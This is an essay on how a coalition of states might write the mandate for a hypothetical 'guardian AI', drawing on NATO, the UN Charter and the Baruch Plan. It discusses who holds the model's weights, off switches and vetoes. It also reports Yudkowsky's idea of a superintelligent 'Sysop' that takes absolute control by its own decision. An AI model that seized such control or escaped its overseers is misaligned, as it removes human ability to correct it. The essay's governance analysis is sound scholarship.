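# Collective Defence and Collective Security as Mandates for a Guardian AI Run by a Coalition of States

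## What a guardian AI is, and two ways to define whom it protects

A guardian AI is a hypothetical, very capable AI system whose only job would be to prevent catastrophes. It would find and stop dangers such as an engineered pandemic, an attack that takes down a continent's power grid, or another AI escaping human control. It would not set taxes, try criminals or otherwise govern.

If a coalition of states ever owned a guardian, its members would have to agree on a mandate, which sets out whom the guardian protects, against what, where it may act and who decides when it acts. Governments have mostly followed one of two models when writing mandates for their armed forces. Under collective defence, the model of NATO's Article 5, members promise to protect one another against attack from outside. Under collective security, the model of the United Nations Charter, all states promise to act against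 any breach of the peace, including one by a member. A guardian that followed NATO's model would have a members-only mandate, and one that followed the Charter's would have a global mandate. The choice matters a good deal to excluded states, meaning those with no say over the guardian, because a guardian that can find and disable a dangerous laboratory in a member state can do the same in an excluded one.

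### The sysop and the nanny

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, was discussing a machine of this sort by 2001. He called it the Sysop, after the system operator who runs a computer network. *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025), a blogger's recollection of hearing him present the idea, describes a superintelligence with absolute control that would enforce safety and prevent rogue AIs. In a mailing-list post, *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty* (2001), Yudkowsky replied to a correspondent who wondered whether the Sysop should be programmed to retire once its charges had matured. He rejected the word "programmed" because a Sysop would be a "Friendly" superintelligence, his term for one reliably good to humans, that had taken the role by its own decision rather than being installed by people. In another post, *Re: The Politics of Dancing*, he called the scenario "a prediction, not a decision" and left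 it to the first such machine to judge whether anybody needed a Sysop, so states would have no mandate to negotiate.

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) proposed a machine whose duties people would write in advance. His AI Nanny would be somewhat smarter than humans and have access to worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots. It would be designed not to change its goals or rapidly increase its own intelligence. It would block technologies that threatened its work, and within 200 years, a limit he admitted was arbitrary, it would hand over to a more intelligent AI. Goertzel expected a Singularity, a runaway growth of technology and intelligence beyond human control, and wanted the AI Nanny to delay it while people worked out how to make it go well. His later journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*,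 also allowed for a nanny that would delay it forever.

Goertzel's argument has five premises: (1) nobody can in practice halt the advance of technology; (2) as technology advances, small groups can do more damage with less money and skill; (3) humans will become less and less able to monitor technology and prevent disasters; (4) an AI nanny is much easier to build than a machine that could safely carry out a full Singularity; and (5) a permanent ban on new technology would be undesirable. The case for a guardian AI uses the second and third premises but drops much of the rest of his proposal, including the nanny's duties to help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity.

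The fourth premise drew the sharpest technical objection. According to *Nanny AI*, an entry on the AI-risk forum LessWrong, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that a safe nanny requires solving most, if not all, of the problems that a fully Friendly AI does. Goertzel thought the hard part was keeping an AI's goals fixed while it rewrites itself, which a nanny never does. That answers only part of the objection, since a machine that never rewrites itself can still start out with badly specified goals. He conceded that he had no perfect solution to that problem, which any guardian AI faces, whoever owns it.

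Goertzel answered the complaint that an AI nanny would need a world government by saying that it would, "sort of". Either one party would install it without asking anybody's permission, or the most powerful governments would cooperate to do so. Either way, a few parties would control a machine that watches over everyone. He did propose strongly inhibiting the nanny from actions whose results a large majority of humans would oppose if they knew of them beforehand, but this relies on the machine's forecast of opinion and gives nobody a vote.

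### What control by a coalition involves

Control of the guardian depends partly on voting rules. A treaty would set how many members must agree before the guardian may, say, break into a foreign computer network, and whether any single member can veto the action. But votes matter only if the people who physically hold the system respect them. A modern AI system consists largely of its weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run it, even in violation of the treaty. So the coalition would also have to decide whether one member keeps the weights, every member gets a copy, or the members split the decryption keys so that, for example, any four of seven governments must cooperate to start the system.

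Off switches raise the same problem. If each member can shut the guardian down alone, any member can end everyone's protection, even when the guardian is about to act against that member. If shutting it down requires a majority, a government in the minority could have the guardian operating on its own soil with no lawful way to stop it. Under either rule, the state that hosts the data centre can cut the power.

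### Wolfers and Claude

Votes, keys and switches determine who directs a guardian AI, but not whom it protects. The standard distinction for answering that question comes from the Swiss-American political scientist Arnold Wolfers, whose essay "Collective Defense versus Collective Security" appeared in 1959 and again in his book *Discord and Collaboration* (1962). In his account, states join in collective defence against an outside power they see as a threat, whereas states that join in collective security commit to opposing any aggressor anywhere, including a friend or ally.

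By then, people were already confusing the two terms. *Collective Security* (1954), an international relations journal article, traced the phrase from its original use for the League of Nations to its newer use for NATO. Wolfers argued that people used the phrase for mutual defence pacts because it made them "more palatable" to a public that disliked alliances, and a U.S. Naval Institute article on alliances (1968) repeated his explanation.

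Inis Claude, an American scholar of international organisation (unrelated to the AI model), gave collective security its fullest theoretical treatment. In *The balance of power revisited*, he recalled presenting it as one of three leading approaches to managing power among states, alongside the balance of power and world government. *Claude*, a reader's notes on his chapter about it, places it halfway between anarchy and world government. It is a second line of defence for when negotiation fails to prevent war. It works against "anonymous" aggressors on behalf of "anonymous" victims, so no state knows beforehand whom it will have to fight or rescue. The conditions are severe. Membership must be universal, several great powers must have roughly equal strength, states must disarm on a large scale and give up much of their control over their own forces, and all of them must trust the system.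 The historian Roland Stromberg calls it a "universal alliance" in *Collective Security* and reports that its early advocates compared it to a posse, the band of settlers who caught criminals before there was a sheriff.

For the drafter of a guardian's mandate, the two models part company on four points.

One difference between collective defence and collective security is who gets protection. An alliance protects its members, and they can insist on it. *High, Dry and Allied* (Rubin, 2026) describes the duty of collective defence as a claim that each ally holds against the others, who lose the freedom to stay out. States outside the alliance have no such claim, whereas under collective security every state has one.

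The two also differ in whom they guard against. An alliance guards against outsiders, whereas under collective security, according to the U.S. Naval Institute article, no enemy is named and any member could become the enemy through its behaviour. The National Interest's *The Illusions of Collective Security* treats this difference between alliances and collective security as the deepest divide in the subject, wider than the gap between an alliance against a known enemy and one against an unknown enemy. A guardian AI mandated to act only against outside threats would have no authority over a reckless laboratory in a member's capital.

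The trigger differs too, and this may be the difference that matters most for a guardian. *The North Atlantic Alliance and Collective Defense at 70* (Schmitt 2019) defines collective defence in law as the right to assist a state that has suffered an armed attack. Collective security aims to maintain security in general, so the UN Security Council may act once it finds a "threat to the peace", even before an attack. The international lawyer Robert Kolb includes egregious human rights violations and illegitimate regimes among the possible triggers. A guardian is meant to act before harm occurs, but an armed-attack trigger, read strictly, would hold it back until the pathogen had been released. A threat trigger would let it act earlier, but somebody must judge what counts as a threat, and states struggle to agree on such definitions. A UN committee took twenty-four years to define aggression,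 and the text it produced in 1974 was tortuous, according to American Foreign Relations' *Collective Security*.

Finally, an alliance usually covers a stated territory, as NATO covers Europe and North America, while collective security has no territorial limit. But a guardian defending a member's hospitals may need to enter a server on another continent, so even a members-only mandate has to specify whether its territorial limits apply to where the harm occurs or where the guardian responds.

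The narrower promise has the better historical record. *The National Interest* ranks alliances against a specified enemy as the most likely to succeed, other things being equal, and collective security as the least likely. Henry Kissinger argues in *Diplomacy* that an alliance exists to create an obligation more predictable than each state's reading of its interests, whereas collective security leaves its principles to be interpreted when a crisis comes, and so works only among states with nearly identical views. These judgements rest on wars between states, though. Nobody can name in advance the group that will build a pathogen, so a guardian alliance would lose some of the advantage of having a known enemy. Drafters can also combine the two models. Schmitt points out that the Organization of American States has both purposes.

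### Scope and control

Whom a guardian protects and who controls it are separate questions, and answers to one do not settle the other.

| | Only some affected states control it | All affected states control it |
|---|---|---|
| **It protects members only** | A guardian on NATO's pattern. The states it protects also direct it, and everyone else has neither protection nor a vote. | Almost empty. Outsiders would vote on a protection that they do not receive. |
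| **It protects everyone** | Goertzel's nanny, by either route. Among existing institutions, the UN Security Council with its five permanent vetoes comes closest. | Claude's collective security in its pure form, a step short of world government. |

An alliance's guardian may affect states it does not protect, for example by being inside their networks. The table also groups the members together, but they may not have equal control over the guardian. If one government holds the weights, the other members of an alliance may have little more real control than states outside it.

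### Goods that leak and defences that frighten

A coalition cannot always limit protection to its members. Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves as much for others and nobody can be excluded, and a club good if it can be shared in the same way but the provider can exclude people. A guardian would produce both. Its software repairs, vaccine designs and private warnings are club goods, because members can withhold them from outsiders. Stopping a pandemic at its source is a public good, because the coalition cannot exclude outsiders from the benefit. Public goods tempt people to benefit without contributing, a problem that, as Rubin notes, Todd Sandler and others have studied at length within alliances. Most of the world could free-ride on a guardian.

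Some public goods are only as good as the weakest contribution to them, a property the economist Jack Hirshleifer named in 1983. A dyke that several landowners maintain protects all of them only up to the height of its lowest stretch. Disease control is often like that, and against such dangers a guardian that covers forty countries thoroughly and ignores the rest may protect the forty rather badly.

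Protection can also provoke other states through the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures make others less safe and lead them to respond. Snyder's *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984) explains that this can happen even if no state wants to attack. No state can be sure of the others' intentions, now or later, so each builds up power, and the others cannot know that the build-up is only for defence. Robert Jervis's *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) argues that the severity of the problem depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether observers can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Where defence has the advantage and looks different from offence, states can make themselves safe without alarming others. A guardian's defensive capabilities would probably be hard to tell from offensive ones, since the surveillance that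 finds a hidden laboratory will also find a hidden missile, and the intrusion that shuts down the laboratory could shut down a ministry.

Snyder described a dilemma for allies, who fear both abandonment, when a partner fails to come to their aid, and entrapment, when a partner drags them into its quarrel. Rubin argues that an ally may justifiably break its promise if it reasonably believes that entrapment is imminent and highly likely, and if warning its partner would not help. A state that shares a guardian AI may have less chance to make that choice, because the guardian could act in the state's name within minutes of a vote the state lost.

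### Dangers that must be stopped everywhere

The case for a global mandate relies heavily on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. In his best-known example, he imagines that physics had allowed anyone to make a nuclear bomb from ordinary materials.

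On his account, a black ball is fatal because of the world's "semi-anarchic default condition". Governments cannot watch their own people closely enough to stop every determined individual, states cannot reliably solve their coordination problems, and among billions of people a few would cause mass destruction even if it did them great harm. The remedies are policing good enough to stop almost anyone in time and global governance strong enough to hold states to agreements. Neither works if it has gaps, since one country that cannot or will not police its laboratories is enough to leave the world exposed. A guardian must therefore stop a danger of this type everywhere.

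Bostrom did not claim to know that the urn holds a black ball, but he thought nobody had good grounds for confidence that it does not. An older objection from the same mailing-list debates also applies to his argument. In *Re: Sysops and enlightened despots*, a correspondent replied that the case for a Sysop depends on two debatable assumptions, that certain technologies are instantly and thoroughly devastating and that the only remedy is to keep them in as few hands as possible. If vaccines, air filters and early warning can limit an attack once it has begun, the danger is no longer all or nothing, and a coalition can protect its members at the border. The argument for acting everywhere is strong for a pathogen that spreads too fast for vaccines to contain and much weaker for one that does not.

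### A pathogen in a non-member state

Suppose a guardian detects a private group that is weeks from releasing an engineered pathogen. The group works in a state outside the coalition, the host state, whose government does not sponsor it and may not know about it. In the airborne variant, the pathogen spreads from person to person and would reach the members by plane soon after release. In the mosquito variant, it spreads only through a mosquito found in the host state and its neighbours, none of which are members, so it would kill a great many people there and nobody in the coalition. The guardian could warn the host government, help members prepare vaccines and border checks, or break into the laboratory's computers and sabotage the work.

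Under a members-only mandate, the guardian must protect members from the airborne variant by whatever method the mandate allows. If vaccines and border checks would be enough, it can stop there. If not, only preventing the release protects anyone, and whether the guardian may do so depends on the drafting. It may not break in if the mandate requires an armed attack to have occurred and confines it to members' territory, but it may if the mandate counts an attack in preparation and lets it act abroad. That the group is private need not matter, since NATO first invoked Article 5, as Schmitt recalls, after a terrorist group's attack. But even the broader mandate gives no weight to deaths in the host state, so a members-only guardian should choose a vaccine that is certain to protect members, and only members, over a risky break-in that might save everybody.

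In the mosquito variant, the same mandate requires no action. It forbids the break-in, because no member is in danger and self-defence therefore cannot justify it. It permits a warning if passing one on would not burden members. The members' governments might still vote to do more, but that would fall outside the mandate.

A global mandate requires the guardian to stop the release in both variants. If the break-in has a fair chance of success, the guardian may not settle for vaccinating the members. It may act without the host government's consent, at least once that government has refused to act or proved unable to, because otherwise any state could shelter such a group by refusing consent. A careful draft would require the guardian to warn the host government first if there is time and no sign that an official would tip off the group.

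The global promise would be hard to keep in the mosquito variant. The victims are Claude's anonymous victims, and the controlling governments would risk a confrontation with the host state without making themselves any safer. The League of Nations faced a similar problem when Italy attacked Ethiopia in 1935. Stromberg relates that the sanctions were too weak to stop the conquest and that Britain and France retreated and offered Mussolini a deal. A guardian might do better, since wrecking a laboratory's computers would cost the guardian's controlling governments far less than an embargo costs a trading nation. But those governments would still face the political risk and be tempted to call the evidence inconclusive.

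If the laboratory is instead in a member state, a members-only guardian, designed to counter outside threats, may have no authority over it, even in the airborne variant. A global guardian must treat it as it would the same laboratory outside the coalition, and act on the territory of a state that helps control the guardian and may hold a veto or an off switch.

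## The United Nations and the Baruch Plan: a mandate to protect everyone, controlled by a few

The United Nations was founded in 1945 to keep the peace for everyone, but the power to order action went to a Security Council in which the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China could each block a decision, even one against itself. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international agency would control atomic energy and no state could veto its own punishment. The Soviet Union would not accept it. A guardian AI with a global mandate and few controllers would face both difficulties, since controllers with a veto could block action against themselves, and powerful states might refuse to join a system without one.

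### From a threat to a response

Under Article 1(1) of the United Nations Charter, the organisation's first purpose is to maintain international peace and security, and to take collective measures against threats to the peace, acts of aggression and other breaches of the peace. The article specifies no enemy or territory, as collective security requires. Under Article 2(6), the organisation must also ensure that non-member states follow the Charter's principles as far as peace requires.

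Under Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, members may not threaten or use force against the territory or political independence of any state. Under Article 2(7), the UN itself may not intervene in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", except to enforce measures under Chapter VII, which deals with threats to the peace. A government could therefore tell the UN to keep out of a laboratory on its soil, but only until the Security Council found that the laboratory threatened the peace and ordered measures against it.

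In Article 24 the members give the Council "primary responsibility" for peace and agree that it acts "on their behalf". In Article 25 they agree to carry out its decisions. Five of the Council's fifteen seats are permanent. The General Assembly, where every member has one vote, elects states to the other ten for two-year terms. At any time, 178 states have therefore promised to obey a body on which they do not sit. This is close to the arrangement that theories of trusteeship describe, in which one party acts for others who do not direct it.

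The Council first has to determine, under Article 39, that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists. Article 40 lets it call for provisional measures, such as a ceasefire. Article 41 covers measures without armed force, including cutting trade, transport, communications and diplomatic relations. Article 42 lets the Council use air, sea or land forces if it considers that those measures would be inadequate or have proved inadequate, so it does not have to try sanctions first.

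The Council has stretched what counts as a threat. In 2004, in Resolution 1540, it ordered every state to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from private groups. In 2014 it declared the scale of the Ebola outbreak in Africa a threat to international peace and security. By these precedents, a private group about to release an engineered pathogen would clearly count as a threat, even if the disease could not spread beyond the group's own region.

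The drafters also meant the Council to have forces. Article 43 commits all members to make troops, assistance and facilities available when the Council calls for them, on terms set by special agreements to be negotiated "as soon as possible". Article 45 adds air contingents that members would hold ready for urgent action. Under Article 47, a Military Staff Committee made up of the five permanent members' chiefs of staff would direct the forces strategically, but the article leaves the question of who would command them for later. Article 44 gives states outside the Council a small right to take part in decisions about using their troops when the Council wants them. The drafters of a guardian's mandate could give a similar right to a state that hosts a data centre but has no seat on the governing body.

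No member ever signed an Article 43 agreement. The Military Staff Committee argued over the terms until 1948. The Soviet Union wanted each of the five permanent members to supply equal forces of the same types, while the United States wanted contributions of comparable weight, so that one country could send ships and another infantry. The committee still exists but has almost nothing to do. The Security Council has the legal power to use force but has never had its own troops.

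Article 51 lets a member under armed attack defend itself, alone or with the help of others, until the Council has taken the measures needed to keep the peace. The drafters meant it as a stopgap, but the Council often takes no such measures, and alliances such as NATO use it as their permanent legal basis. Article 53 requires a regional organisation to get the Council's authorisation before taking enforcement action. NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999 without this authorisation, though it had it when it bombed Libya in 2011.

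### Five states beyond enforcement

Under Article 27(3) of the UN Charter, Security Council decisions on anything but procedure need nine of the fifteen votes, including "the concurring votes of the permanent members". A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council is deciding on peaceful settlement, but not when it is deciding on enforcement, so a permanent member can veto enforcement against itself.

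If a permanent member invades its neighbour, it can veto any Security Council resolution that would find it guilty of aggression, impose sanctions or authorise force. The General Assembly cannot suspend the invader under Article 5 or expel it under Article 6 without the Council's recommendation, which the invader can also veto. The victim could sue in the International Court of Justice if the Court had jurisdiction, but Article 94 leaves the Council to enforce the judgment. Nicaragua won such a case against the United States in 1986, and the United States vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply. The other members cannot amend the Charter to remove the veto without the invader's consent, because Article 108 requires all five permanent members to ratify any amendment.

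Article 2(4) of the UN Charter imposes the same duties on the five permanent members of the Security Council as on every other state, but each of the five can veto enforcement against itself or any state it chooses to protect. Under the same voting rule, a guardian AI could be authorised to act against a secret laboratory in Peru, but not against an identical one in France unless the French government agreed.

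### Korea, Kuwait and Ukraine

The Council was able to authorise its first war because the Soviet Union, one of the five permanent members, was absent and could not veto it. When North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950, the Soviet delegate had been boycotting the Council since January because the Nationalist government in Taiwan held China's seat. Within two days the Council had declared a breach of the peace and recommended that members help South Korea. In July it asked them to put their troops under a commander whom the United States would choose. Sixteen countries sent combat forces. The Soviet government argued that the resolutions were void because an absent member had not concurred, but the war went ahead under the UN flag. The Soviet delegate returned on 1 August, and the Council took no further measures against North Korea.

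The response to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990 came closer to the drafters' intention. The Council condemned the invasion the same day and imposed a trade embargo four days later. On 29 November it authorised states cooperating with Kuwait to use "all necessary means" if Iraq had not left by 15 January 1991. Twelve members voted for this, Cuba and Yemen voted against, and China abstained, which by long practice does not count as a veto. This agreement depended on the Soviet Union, then in its last year, wanting good relations with Washington. An American-led coalition drove Iraq out by the end of February. The Military Staff Committee directed neither war. Both times the Council authorised a coalition to use its members' own forces under American command, so a mandate given on behalf of all UN members was in practice controlled by even fewer states than sat on the Council.

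After Korea, the United States proposed the Uniting for Peace resolution to get around the Soviet veto, and the General Assembly adopted it in November 1950. If disagreement among the permanent members stops the Council from acting on an apparent threat to the peace, breach of the peace or act of aggression, the Assembly can take up the matter at once and recommend collective measures. These can include armed force if there has been a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Nine Council members or a majority of all UN members can call an emergency session within 24 hours, and permanent members cannot veto the Council's request because the vote is procedural. The resolution fits awkwardly with Article 11(2), which requires the Assembly to refer questions that need "action" to the Council. In 1962 the International Court of Justice accepted that the Council's responsibility for peace is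 primary rather than exclusive, but reserved coercive action to the Council.

The General Assembly's recommendations are not binding, and two crises in 1956 showed how much that mattered. Britain and France vetoed Security Council action over their attack on Egypt, and the Soviet Union vetoed action over its intervention in Hungary. The Assembly took up both crises under Uniting for Peace. Britain and France withdrew, partly because the United States had refused to support the falling pound, and the Assembly sent a peacekeeping force with Egypt's consent. The Soviet army stayed in Hungary because no other great power put real pressure behind the Assembly's recommendations.

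The UN's response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 followed the Hungarian pattern. The next day, eleven Council members voted to deplore the invasion, China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstained, and Russia vetoed the resolution. The Council then called an emergency session of the General Assembly over Russia's objection. On 2 March the Assembly demanded withdrawal by 141 votes to 5, with 35 abstentions, but the war continued. In February 2025, on the war's third anniversary, the Council adopted a resolution that called for a swift end to the conflict but did not name an aggressor. Since April 2022 the Assembly has also met to debate each new veto, which makes a veto more embarrassing but does not override it.

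If the owners of a guardian AI were deadlocked, an equivalent of Uniting for Peace would let a wider assembly ask individual owners to act with their own systems. The assembly could not start the guardian itself if the blocking state held its keys.

### Why the five have a veto

In June 1945, the four great powers that had convened the San Francisco conference openly defended their veto. They argued that the states with the main burden of keeping the peace could not be expected to act on a decision they had not agreed to. Tom Connally, a senator in the American delegation, told the smaller countries that they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but they would also have torn up the Charter, and he tore up a copy in front of them. Delegates also remembered the League of Nations, which the United States had never joined and which Japan, Germany and Italy had left in the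 1930s.

The other argument for the veto is that a vote to use force against the Soviet Union would have started a third world war with the UN on one side, which would have been far worse than a paralysed Council. The permanent members have not fought an all-out war with one another since 1945, although nuclear weapons probably explain this more than voting rules do. American and Chinese troops did fight in Korea, but Beijing did not hold China's seat at the time.

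Herbert Evatt, Australia's foreign minister, led the smaller states in objecting that the veto would exempt the countries most able to commit aggression from a system meant to restrain aggressors. The veto's defenders mostly conceded this but argued that no system was possible without the exemption. That is a reason for the Council not to try to coerce a great power, but a much weaker reason to let a great power shield others, as Russia has repeatedly done for the Syrian government and the United States for Israel. The best reply is that coercing a client state can draw its patron into the conflict, which is sometimes true.

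Much of the case for the veto would also apply to a guardian. A great power that others could outvote might stay out and build a rival system, and breaking into the networks of a nuclear-armed state could start the war that the veto is meant to prevent. But a veto over a guardian could do more harm. Most of the people killed in an invasion that the Council fails to stop are in one region, while an airborne pathogen that a guardian fails to stop may kill people anywhere, including in the country that cast the veto. A government would therefore seldom want to protect private criminals on its own soil, and would more likely insist on dealing with them itself, but it would be harder to get it to accept action against its own weapons programme.

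### An agency that would own the dangerous plants

Atomic weapons were such a case in 1946, when only the United States had them. That January, the General Assembly's first resolution created a twelve-member UN Atomic Energy Commission. The commission was to propose ways to confine atomic energy to peaceful uses, remove atomic bombs from national arsenals, and protect states that complied from states that cheated.

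An American committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, whose consultants included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, had a plan ready by March. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) recounts that the committee assumed inspections alone would not work. It therefore proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the mines and run all the dangerous plants itself. The Authority would spread those plants among countries in a "strategic balance", so that no one state would hold most of them if the arrangement collapsed.

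President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American position, and Baruch made the plan harder on violators and easier on private mining companies. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed that the Authority manage or own every atomic activity that could threaten world security, and license and inspect the rest. Baruch thought this would make cheating easy to detect, because any dangerous plant in other hands would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to guess what the owner meant to do with it.

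He also wanted the Authority to have the sole right to do research on atomic explosives, because only the best-informed agency in the world could recognise misuse. A guardian AI would likewise need a good deal of knowledge about how to make an engineered pathogen in order to spot one, and whoever controlled the AI would have access to that knowledge.

Baruch considered punishment central. The treaty would set serious penalties, "as immediate and certain in their execution as possible", for offences such as illegally possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants or interfering with its work. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he said, adding that he meant this only for atomic energy. He opposed a veto because a violator could act quickly. Once the Authority had built plants in several countries, a government that seized one might have a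 bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its full knowledge of how to produce them only after a system of control was working and punishments were in place. Until then, it would release information and yield control as each stage required. Truman refused any agreement that would remove American weapons without a guarantee that the Soviet Union could not build its own, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. OSTI's *International Control*, a U.S. Department of Energy history, adds that the United States was demobilising its army while Soviet troops remained in Europe, and saw the bomb as its deterrent.

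### Gromyko's reply

Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed reversing the order. His three-page *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946) would have bound its signatories to renounce atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks within three months. Control would come afterwards, with two committees working on the exchange of scientific information and ways to prevent misuse. Violations would be a crime against humanity, but each country would set the penalties in its own law, so a government that cheated would have been responsible for punishing itself.

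The Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), cabled home that Gromyko stressed the importance of unanimity without mentioning the veto directly, and that Canada, Britain, China, Brazil and Mexico backed Baruch's approach. Evatt, a longtime opponent of the veto, was chairing.

The Soviet objections had some merit. Gromyko argued that the atomic secret could not stay permanently with one country or group of countries, according to the National Library of New Zealand's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report from that June. In October the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned the Baruch Plan as a way to keep the American monopoly. Zaidi and Dafoe find some support for this charge in the plan's order of steps. The plan began with a survey of raw materials, so the Soviet Union would have revealed where its uranium was before the United States gave up anything of comparable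 value. Because the Americans could have abandoned the process early and lost little, Zaidi and Dafoe call the sequence a "hidden U.S. veto". Gromyko's sequence had the opposite fault, because the Americans would have destroyed their only bombs before anybody could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

Majority voting worried the Soviet side as much as timing. A New Zealand parliamentary paper in the National Library of New Zealand records the Soviet complaint, in a later debate, that the majority's plan would create a trust that the United States dominated through votes "on which they could always count". The complaint was fair, since most UN members leaned towards Washington at the time. The American proposals of 5 December 1946, which Gromyko sent to Moscow in *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov* (1946), would have let the Commission decide when each stage of disarmament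 was complete, so the date on which the United States had to give up its bombs would have depended on a body where it could expect to win most votes.

Both sides moved a little that autumn. The Soviet government had seemed to oppose all inspection, but the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* uses Stalin's cables to show that in November he approved adding permanent international control through special inspection bodies to the Soviet proposals. In December Gromyko went further and accepted that inspectors should decide everyday matters by majority, without a veto, but he would not give up the veto over punishment in the Security Council.

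### The vote of December 1946

Baruch wanted a vote before the Commission's membership changed at the end of the year. Most of the Commission resisted him at first, according to Time's *Atomic Age*, which described months of inflexible American diplomacy. On 20 December the Commission approved the plan in principle by ten votes to none, with Poland abstaining, after Gromyko had withdrawn from the discussion. The Harvard Crimson's *Formula for U.S. Atomic Control Approved* (1946) credits the approval to a Canadian compromise that left the wording to a working committee.

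The final vote came on 30 December. According to Peter Kihss's New York Herald Tribune article (1946), reprinted in *1946: Creating the Postwar World*, Gromyko complained that the American proposals undermined the unanimity of the five great powers and contradicted the Charter. He called it "light-minded" to suggest, as Baruch had, that only would-be violators wanted a veto. The commission's report, which included the ban on using the veto to protect violators, passed by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining.

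The Commission could only make recommendations, however, and its report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Council asked for a second report in March 1947, and the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution approving the Commission's work in June 1948, not immediately, as retellings often have it. By then the plan had long since failed. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

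The proposal to remove the veto could itself be vetoed, and it probably mattered less than either side pretended. Zaidi and Dafoe judge the veto strategically worthless on this question, since the only real sanction if the system broke down was the threat of war. The Commission came close to admitting this in its own report, which noted that a grave violation might give rise to the right of self-defence, which needs no vote in the Council. The Authority would have had inspectors but no army, so if it had caught the Soviet Union cheating, only the United States and its friends could have done something about it. Removing the veto would have let them act in the name of the whole UN, and the Soviet Union understandably objected to that.

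It is also unclear whether any version of the plan could have succeeded. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945. Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb, and that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up his. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the American administration had also lost hope of an agreement, and that both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. The episode is therefore weak evidence about what two governments that wanted an agreement could have achieved.

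### A Baruch Plan for AI

Several campaigners now want a similar plan for AI, most explicitly the activist Rufo Guerreschi in *As States Charge Towards Superintelligence* (2024). Like the 1946 Baruch Plan, his proposal would give a global body authority over the most dangerous work and allow no veto. He overstates the Baruch Plan when he describes it as amounting to a federal and democratic world government, since Baruch wanted as little interference as possible outside atomic energy.

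Guerreschi blames the Baruch Plan's failure on the need for every great power's consent at the start. His alternative follows the way the US constitution was made, which began with a few states and took effect once nine of the thirteen had ratified it. As few as seven diverse states would agree on the rules for an assembly, which would at first give more votes to richer, more populous and more powerful countries. Others could then join, though the United States and China could enter only together. This would stop a superpower from blocking the drafting but would not bind one that stayed away, and Guerreschi accepts that the AI superpowers must eventually take part. The comparison with the US is also imperfect, because the thirteen states were neighbours who had just won a war together and already shared a congress.

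Guerreschi's later appeal, written for the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the superpowers first. He now leads a Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, which tries to reach people who influence President Trump so that he will lead a treaty jointly with Xi Jinping. Guerreschi argues that a treaty signed by a hundred nations would not matter without those two, and that the outcome is "all in the hands of two men". He lists the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio among the prominent people who have called for the model or endorsed it, but in the words he quotes, Bengio calls it only an important avenue to explore. Such a treaty would protect everyone on terms settled by two governments, with fewer great powers at the centre than the Charter has.

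Others draw more modest lessons. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, argues that AI agreements should also draw on the later Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, because those let each superpower check the other's compliance while relying less on inspectors in the other's territory. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026), a blog post that compares the plan to a pause in AI development, concludes among other things that international agreements are hard, especially with dictatorships.

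The analogy is weakest on the technology. Baruch could base his system on control of uranium and thorium because nobody could make nuclear fuel without them. The nearest equivalent for AI is probably the advanced chips that train the largest models. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that private companies develop most AI, that knowledge of it is far more widespread than atomic knowledge was, and that controlling its supply chain would disrupt far more industry. They also argue that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack, whereas AI has no obvious point at which more stops being useful. A leading state would thus have even less reason than Truman had to give up its advantage early.

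Neither of Guerreschi's appeals sets out who would give up what first, the question on which the American and Soviet plans differed most. A coalition building a guardian AI would face the same question as soon as one member had the best model. That member would offer to place its weights in joint custody at the last stage, and the others would want to know who decides when that stage has begun.

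## NATO: a members-only promise that came to be used beyond its members

By 1949 the Soviet veto had made the Security Council useless against the Soviet Union, the country that Western Europe feared most. Twelve states in Europe and North America therefore signed the North Atlantic Treaty. Their alliance, NATO, spent forty years preparing for a Soviet invasion and went to war only after the Cold War had ended. Neither of the two campaigns that outsiders objected to most, over Kosovo in 1999 and in Libya in 2011, was a response to an attack on a member.

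A coalition that gave its guardian AI a mandate to defend only its members would be telling other states that they had nothing to fear unless they attacked. NATO's members have told outsiders the same thing since 1949.

### What Articles 5 and 6 promise

NATO's central promise is in Article 5 of *The North Atlantic Treaty* (1949). The parties agree that an armed attack on any of them "in Europe or North America" counts as an attack on all, and that each will help the victim with "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force". They rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter and must tell the Security Council what measures they take.

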